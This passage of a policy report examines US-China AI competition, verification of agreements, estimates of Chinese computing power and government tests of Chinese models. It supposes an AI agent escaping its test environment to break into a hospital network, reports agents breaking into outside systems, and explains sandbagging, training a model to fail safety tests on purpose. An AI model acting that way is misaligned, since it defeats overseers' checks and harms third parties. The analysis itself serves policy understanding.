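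If the leader instead hands over all its permitted research once it is nine months old, the laggard will still be about nine months behind in general knowledge a year later. If the leader then stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing with nearly as good a chance as before, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because it receives technology the leader has already tested.

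In Stafford and Trager's model, research succeeds at unpredictable times, new technologies sometimes harm everyone, and the first country to reach a transformative form of AI gains a large advantage. Whether the bargain works depends on the gap:

- If small, near-term advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race as long as the laggard is far enough behind.
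- If those advances are more valuable and the stakes of being first are also high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal.

When the rewards for pre-eminence are high, Stafford and Trager find that the gap between leader and laggard must be "neither too large nor too small" for a deal to work. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard, so it has no reason to share. When the two are almost level, the laggard has a good chance of winning and would presumably want more for giving up that chance than the leader would offer.

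A government would need a fairly good estimate of the gap to know whether this bargain was available. Stafford and Trager leave open how anyone would measure research progress, so their model can't be used to work out whether the right gap is three months or three years. IFP puts Chinese and open-weight models around eight months behind the frontier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. If he is right, the gap may already be too small for the bargain.

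Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. One reason is that a leader who hides a discovery often cannot profit from it, because selling a product would reveal it. This reason is weaker for AI, because a company can use an internal model to speed up its own research without selling anything. It is also unclear what a leader in AI could safely share, because a method that makes a general-purpose model better at medicine may make it better at AI research too. Civilian nuclear reactors are at least different machines from bombs, although some critics think civilian nuclear help has spread weapons technology.

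The nuclear precedent is encouraging but not conclusive. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some held back because an ally's weapons protected them. No ally could offer China similar protection against American AI. President Trump also does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

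So far the two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced that the two countries would meet again for the dialogue by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

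Notifying a government of an incident is very different from disclosing capabilities. The government would learn that something has gone wrong and that nobody intended an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the break-in. To prevent this, Washington would have to reveal what the agent did and how to stop it, but not how good the company's best model is or how many chips the company has. Even so, a careful reader would infer a little about American capabilities from the break-in itself.

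The example is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside systems, including an Australian government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notifications. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful during tensions if it protected sensitive information well enough.

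Some Chinese commentary has been more specific about what the channel needs. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), suggested that the November talks begin with a common scale for grading risks. The two sides would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what would happen if a country failed to report one. Enforcing that last provision would require a way to detect incidents the other side had not reported, so agreed disclosure would still need verification.

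Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, went a little beyond incidents on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would not reveal the results, but if both countries used the same tests, they could later compare results without first arguing about what the scores meant.

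Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because checking whether a human approved an attack would require seeing software and procedures that no army shows its rivals.

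The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave its date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the round took place or what it produced. Neither government is known to have agreed to disclose its models' capabilities or its stock of chips to the other.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that governments agree, as a next step, on what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could publish its rules and show that it enforced them without revealing how advanced its unreleased models were. But it would be hard to show that a company had tested an internal model without admitting that the model existed.

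### Whether talks would help a cheat or a spy

A government might join such talks in bad faith. It could declare nine data centres, welcome inspectors to all of them and train its best model in an undeclared tenth. A rival that trusted the inspections might slow its own AI development and end up worse off than if it had signed nothing. A government could also prolong the negotiations while it caught up.

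The talks would also help each side collect intelligence. An inspector who counts chips also sees how the racks are wired and cooled. A list of engineers to interview also identifies people an intelligence service could try to recruit. If a country shares its tests for dangerous abilities, the other side learns what those tests miss and could train a model to fail them on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*. Methods that give inspectors a yes or no without showing them the underlying data would reduce these problems, but most of these methods are not ready.

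Supporters of agreed disclosure reply that neither side has to rely on the other's honesty, because governments would keep spying. In the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check on each other by national technical means and promised not to interfere with each other's. IFP gives an earlier example, Project Vela, an American programme to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

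IFP wants American intelligence agencies to do the same for AI by finding out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so the agencies would look for the rest. If governments needed an agreement before the verification technology was ready, the agencies would probably have to do much of the checking themselves. The Senate's intelligence bill would have the agencies assess any such agreement before the United States joined it.

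An agreement would also make the agencies' work easier. Without one, an analyst who finds a large data centre has to work out what its chips are calculating. If the agreement requires both countries to declare all their large sites, the analyst only has to check whether this one is on the list. An undeclared site is a violation whatever it is used for. And if the agreement allows inspections on request, the government can ask to visit the site without explaining how it was found.

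This works only if the agencies have a good chance of finding an undeclared site and would report one even to a president who was proud of the agreement. They would also have to keep their collection within limits the other side could tolerate. IFP wants American agencies to recruit sources among Chinese regulators and laboratory executives and to collect from laboratories' computer systems. If China caught them doing this during an inspection programme, it might expel the inspectors, and the United States would lose access that its spies could not easily replace.

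## What chips, data centres and electricity reveal

Without inspectors to count a rival's chips, a government has to estimate how much AI the rival could train. It can find the rival's data centres and work out what they hold, or add up the chips the country has bought, made, smuggled and rented. Private researchers do both with commercial satellite images and public records. An intelligence agency should do at least as well, since it has better cameras, intercepted messages and sometimes a source inside a company.

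### Finding a site and estimating its power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres explains that its researchers usually hear of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

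An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it has cooling units on the roof or around the building to remove the chips' heat, a row of diesel generators beside it for backup power, and a substation nearby. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

The cooling units are the best visible clue to a data centre's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site must remove. Epoch's researchers identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the amount stated in a permit. They then subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power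 supplies to get the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers. The whole site usually needs 1.2 times the IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

Analysts can check their estimates against paper records. American operators need air-quality permits for their generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators. Companies sometimes announce a site's power or its number of chips. Epoch had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Abroad, analysts can look for the same details in tenders and local government notices.

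Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. The error could be larger at an unfamiliar kind of site, because the researchers adjusted their model to fit some of the figures they tested it against. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, after mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another. Other researchers may find the work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

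Grid records would help because they show how much power a site actually uses, while cooling units show only how much it could use. According to Epoch AI, the average power draw of the data centres it tracks is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. An agency with a site's electricity data could tell whether the chips were busy, but not what they were doing.

### From megawatts to a training run

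To estimate how many chips a given amount of power can run, an analyst needs to know how much electricity each chip uses, including its share of what the server and network use. For some chips, Epoch multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to cover these extras, so a chip rated at 800 watts needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a site contains, so it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

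The following example is illustrative. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, so there are about 70,000 chips. Each can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of that, which is its *utilisation*. If the whole site trains one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The analyst can see the cooling units but has to guess how heavily the chips were used, how long the training run lasted and how much of the site it used. The table shows how much each guess affects the result.

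| What varies | Lowest result (FLOP) | Highest result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, from 25% to 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Duration, from 30 to 120 days | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of the site used, from 30% to 100% | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| All three together | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result is about 27 times the lowest, whereas the usual error in Epoch's power estimates would change the result by a factor of only 1.4 in either direction. Better satellites would therefore do little to narrow the range. An engineer who knew when the run began and how many chips it used would help much more.

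The speed of the chips is uncertain too. Epoch believes most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the earlier standard of 16-bit numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones.

### What outsiders can see in China

Epoch's database covers 96 sites, which Epoch estimates hold 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the sites are American, so its coverage of China is probably much lower. Many American permits are online, and researchers can sometimes use drone footage to see whether a site is running, but they have far less of this material for China.

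Other analysts have the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it lacked information. Announcements can lead to overestimates, because planned projects may open late, shrink or never open. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cited a government-affiliated Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, and identified more than 750 exaFLOPS of projected capacity (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second).

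Researchers can still learn a lot about a Chinese site once they have found it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony. By June 2025, coloured blurs on some of the cooling fans showed that they were spinning and that the first building was in use. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of its cooling towers. In May, the researchers judged that a second building had opened, partly because cars were parked outside it. A third was running by August, and a local government notice about completed construction led them to expect a fourth by December.

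Epoch estimates that the campus now has 170 MW of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Researchers use this unit, the *H100-equivalent*, to compare chips of different makes by their rated speed. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, needs only about 0.85 because its chips are more efficient. An analyst who knew Horinger's IT power exactly but wrongly assumed that it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its computing power at 200,000 H100-equivalents.

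Colossus 2 has more computing power than any other site in Epoch AI's database, and Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's size. But China may have a larger site that nobody outside the country has found.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

An analyst who counts chips can include those in buildings nobody has found. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to add up every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. It grouped the chips by how the companies got access to them.

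| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are public companies that report their sales. They rarely disclose how many chips they sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue, as its *Methodology* for chip sales explains. A change in policy could quickly make these figures out of date. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that an American rule of January 2026 could permit the export of up to one million chips as powerful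 as Nvidia's H200. If all of them were delivered, they would add roughly a million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Zakaria thinks China had bought legally since 2020.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. The main doubt is whether the chips perform to specification. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. RAND's *Full Stack* reported in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

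China's domestic chip production is easier to forecast than smuggling because it depends on a few scarce parts. Huawei's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories make in small quantities. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. An agency could therefore watch the memory factories for early warning of a jump in Chinese production.

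### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. She combined two estimates of her own to get this figure.

For the first, Juniewicz collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had disappeared from legal trade. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and journalists reported that tens of thousands of chips were missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators must also have missed other shipments. Juniewicz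 assumed that they had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggled chips and thought the evidence too weak to narrow that range. This method gave her a central estimate of 530,000.

For the second estimate, she multiplied the estimated number of dealers selling smuggled chips inside China by their likely sales. In 2024 there were probably between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates overlap a good deal, which makes them slightly more credible, but both rely on investigative journalism and sometimes on the same cases.

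Juniewicz's total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because she thinks more of the smuggled chips were new and powerful. A single news story can also change such estimates substantially. Zakaria's central estimate for 2025 smuggling rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

Customs records can reveal signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but it does not prove that much was smuggled, because countries also record trade differently for innocent reasons.

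### Chips that China rents

American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the rules set no limit on how much a customer can rent, and that providers do not appear to share the figures with the US government either.

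Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals between China and the data centre. A reader replied, probably correctly, that the delay should not prevent training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so if they are all in one building in Malaysia, it hardly matters that the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

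A government assessing a rival should probably list rented chips separately from those the rival owns. Rented chips add to what the rival can train in a normal year, but the provider can cut them off in a crisis. A simple way for Washington to learn more would be to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as Zakaria recommends.

### How much computing power China has

The two estimates are close once Zakaria's rented chips are excluded. His total is then about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, while Juniewicz's figures imply about 1.9 million in China at the end of 2025, with more smuggled chips and fewer from other sources. The estimates are not independent, however, because Zakaria took many of his sales figures from Epoch.

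Zakaria's 1.8 million is about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents he gives for the world. In October 2026 Epoch used customs and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. If rented chips count as Chinese, China's share of Zakaria's total rises to 14 per cent. An American official could quote 9 or 14 per cent from the same article, depending on whether the question was where the chips are or who can use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total at around 5 million H100-equivalents, so Google alone probably has more than all of China on either count.

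ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from the work that Chinese chips do. In *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that running models for users, known as *inference*, kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. He assumed that inference chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. He added about 128,000 for training, which made roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China had ever bought were in use at any moment, and arrived at 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's estimate.

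This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Corvino had assumed 10 per cent instead of 20, the total would have been 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would have been 1.9 million. He also seems to have counted idle time twice, because his 558,000 already includes chips that are idle. By his figures, only about 270,000 are busy on average. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, half his published total.

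Official Chinese figures are inconclusive. Tao (2025) reported in *China's AI compute centers* that China had announced 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision by June 2025, and that the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. But a reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official speech that gave a figure of 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech also used 16-bit precision, which is close to the outside estimates, but only about 800,000 if it used 8-bit precision.

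Most of these estimates describe the end of 2025, and the world's AI computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled during 2025. A year-old estimate of a country's total may therefore be badly out of date, although the country's share of the world total may have changed much less.

### Why capacity is not capability

Figures for computing capacity leave out much of what determines how good a country's AI models are. By Epoch's count, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, yet Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind American ones, though that comparison may understate the difference.

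A country uses most of its chips for things other than training its best model. Corvino estimates that China has at least 558,000 chips and uses less than a quarter of them for training. He divides that training among five major companies, ten smaller laboratories, five state and military organisations, and developers of systems such as self-driving cars. RAND adds that China allocates some chips to companies inefficiently. China's total number of chips could therefore double without benefiting its best laboratory.

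Rated speed is also a poor guide to how well chips run finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but Zakaria thinks it is arguably better at inference because it has so much memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. An analyst who looked only at H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate how many customers China could serve, or how many AI agents it could run at once.

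Even a correct estimate of a site's computing power may not reveal who trains models there. Cloud companies rent chips to several developers and often keep the terms secret. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre but Anthropic as its user. An analyst who assumed the owner trained its own models there would credit the computing power to the wrong company.

Developers can also split the training of one model across several sites, and might do so to hide a violation of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres unless such runs are forbidden. Satellite images of the largest data centres are therefore more useful for tracking open competition than for detecting violations.

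DeepSeek's V3 shows that an important model may need little of a country's computing capacity. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same rated speed as H100s. The illustrative site with 70,000 chips could do that in 40 hours. Corvino suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their computing and adds 50% to be safe, which gives 60 hours. Neither figure includes earlier experiments and failed attempts, which may have needed much more. But an agency watching only for runs that fill a large data centre for months would not have noticed V3.

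### The same chips a year later

Developers keep finding better training methods, so each year they can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and Thiergart regard this *algorithmic progress* as one of the main difficulties in checking what a country is training. Outsiders can't see it in satellite images, and even developers find it hard to measure. The table therefore shows three assumed rates, applied to the illustrative run that took 90 days at a 100 MW site.

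| Compute needed a year later for an equally capable model | Days at the same site | Site needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 45 | 50 MW |
| One-third | 30 | 33 MW |
| One-tenth | 9 | 10 MW |

If the power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to one-third each year, a laboratory that needs a 100 MW site now could use a 33 MW site after one year and an 11 MW site after two. Epoch says it may miss data centres below 100 MW. A government that knew about every Chinese site large enough to train a certain model in 2026 might therefore miss many that could train an equally good one in 2027.

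Whether this changes the capability gap depends on who has the better methods. When a laboratory publishes a discovery, its rivals can also use it to train better models with the same chips, but a secret discovery helps only the laboratory that made it. At the same assumed rate, a country with one-third of its rival's compute could train an equally capable model if its methods were a year ahead. An analyst who assumed that both countries used the same methods would wrongly conclude that the country with less compute was far behind.

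More chips make better methods easier to find because researchers can test more ideas at once. Corvino allows 50 million chip-hours a year for such experiments in China, about 18 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Computing capacity is therefore some guide to future methods, but an agency would learn more from a laboratory's own researchers.

### What capacity figures can support

Analysts can be more confident about what a country could not have done. If they know roughly how many chips it has, they can estimate the maximum number of very large training runs it could finish in a year. The table assumes that every chip trains models continuously, at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The first column of results uses Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China, and the second uses the top of his range, including chips rented abroad.

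| Size of each run | Most runs in a year with 1.8 million H100-equivalents | Most runs in a year with 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 227 | 605 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 22 | 60 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 | 6 |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double these limits. Actual training probably falls well below them, because most chips are busy with other work and many are in places where they can't easily work together. Corvino's estimate for all Chinese training in a year comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of one run of 10²⁷. If an informant claimed that China had completed twenty runs of 10²⁸ FLOP in the past year, an analyst could reject the claim with some confidence. The limits do not cap the abilities of the resulting models, since a smaller run with better methods might produce a better model.

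The same reasoning applies to a single site. Horinger would need more than three years to do as much training as Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. A Chinese developer with access to chips like Horinger's would have to combine about 14 such sites to match Colossus 2. That would require a lot of construction and very fast connections between the sites, and an agency could look for both.

Capacity figures also give early warning, because data centres are slow to build. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the outer structure to full operation. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg has reported plans for a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but analysts can check it by watching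 for cleared land, substations and cooling units. If the gigawatt covers the whole site and its chips are no more efficient than Horinger's, it would hold about 340,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Colossus 2 has now. Newer Huawei chips might be considerably more efficient, but analysts could not tell from images which ones DeepSeek had ordered.

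## What can be learned about the models themselves

A government usually learns more about a foreign model by running it than by measuring the data centre behind it. Most of China's leading AI start-ups publish the parameters of their best models, so CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, can download the models and run them on its own servers. The developer doesn't see the questions and can't swap in a different model during the test.

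### Tests of released models

In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but Kimi solved only 40 per cent of the hacking challenges in a test called Cybench, against 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, the two were about level, with 93.1 per cent for Kimi and 91.8 for GPT-5. CAISI did not estimate from these results how many months separated the two models.

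CAISI did give a figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 on nine sets of tasks in five fields. The table shows six of the results CAISI (2026) published. DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
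| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve hard school mathematics problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combines such results by treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so its chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, giving each field equal weight. It then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a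 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In the results DeepSeek had reported, on tests it chose itself, V4 Pro appeared to match American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train on the questions. But CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, and the gap it measured would have been smaller if it had given mathematics more weight.

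CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On PortBench it scored 42 per cent, well below Opus 4.8's 61 per cent.

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for cyber tasks in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed American models. In 2025 the institute measured gaps of six to ten months.

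UK AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. UK AISI then had them attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model at the time. The headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them.

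Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

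### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI combines many public tests into a single index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index and estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January.

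| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
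| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though people often use one to measure the other. The two gaps are similar at the moment because the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. But the table of models published by Epoch AI also includes open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, and Chinese models that Alibaba sells only as a service. China could be closer to the frontier than the open-weight gap suggests if Alibaba kept its best model closed, and the open-weight gap would shrink without any Chinese progress if OpenAI released the weights of a very strong model.

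The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. If a Chinese laboratory releases a new model every six months, and each is four months behind at release, the laboratory's best public model will be ten months behind just before the next release. Measuring only on release days would give a gap of four months, while averaging over the year would give seven.

American models' scores also rise in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, describes three ways to compare them. An analyst can match the Chinese model with the next American model above it, match it with the next one below, or draw smooth lines through both countries' results and compare those. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, was five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro,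 which scored 153.5, or more than eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, which scored 150.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's four-month figure, which corresponds to an average gap of 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The American models probably made several large jumps in a short time, so Chinese developers were 8 points behind even though they were only four months late.

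Percentages are even easier to misread. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in April, the same month CAISI tested V4 Pro and put it eight months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 per cent in May to 3 per cent by October, according to The Straits Times. Scores bunch together when a test has become easy for every leading model. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the science questions and 39 points behind on the hacking challenges.

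Details of the set-up can also change a score by several points. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent better in mathematics when CAISI used a prompt Z.ai had written for the purpose. On ExploitBench, the test with the 41 Chrome flaws, it scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later.

CAISI also turned off the American models' outer safeguards in these tests to measure the most they could do. The public versions block many dangerous requests, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. For an ordinary criminal, GLM-5.2 is therefore closer to the best available model than the gap in months implies.

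The best published Chinese models appear to have been four to eight months behind for most of 2026, and closer to four on some cyber tasks. CNAS's *Red Lines* used a wider range of three to twelve months, according to a Chinese translation.

### What the tests miss

All these figures leave out internal models. The public gap is still accurate if both countries hold models back for about three months, but it is off by about three months if only one does. Testers may also lose some of their current access. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

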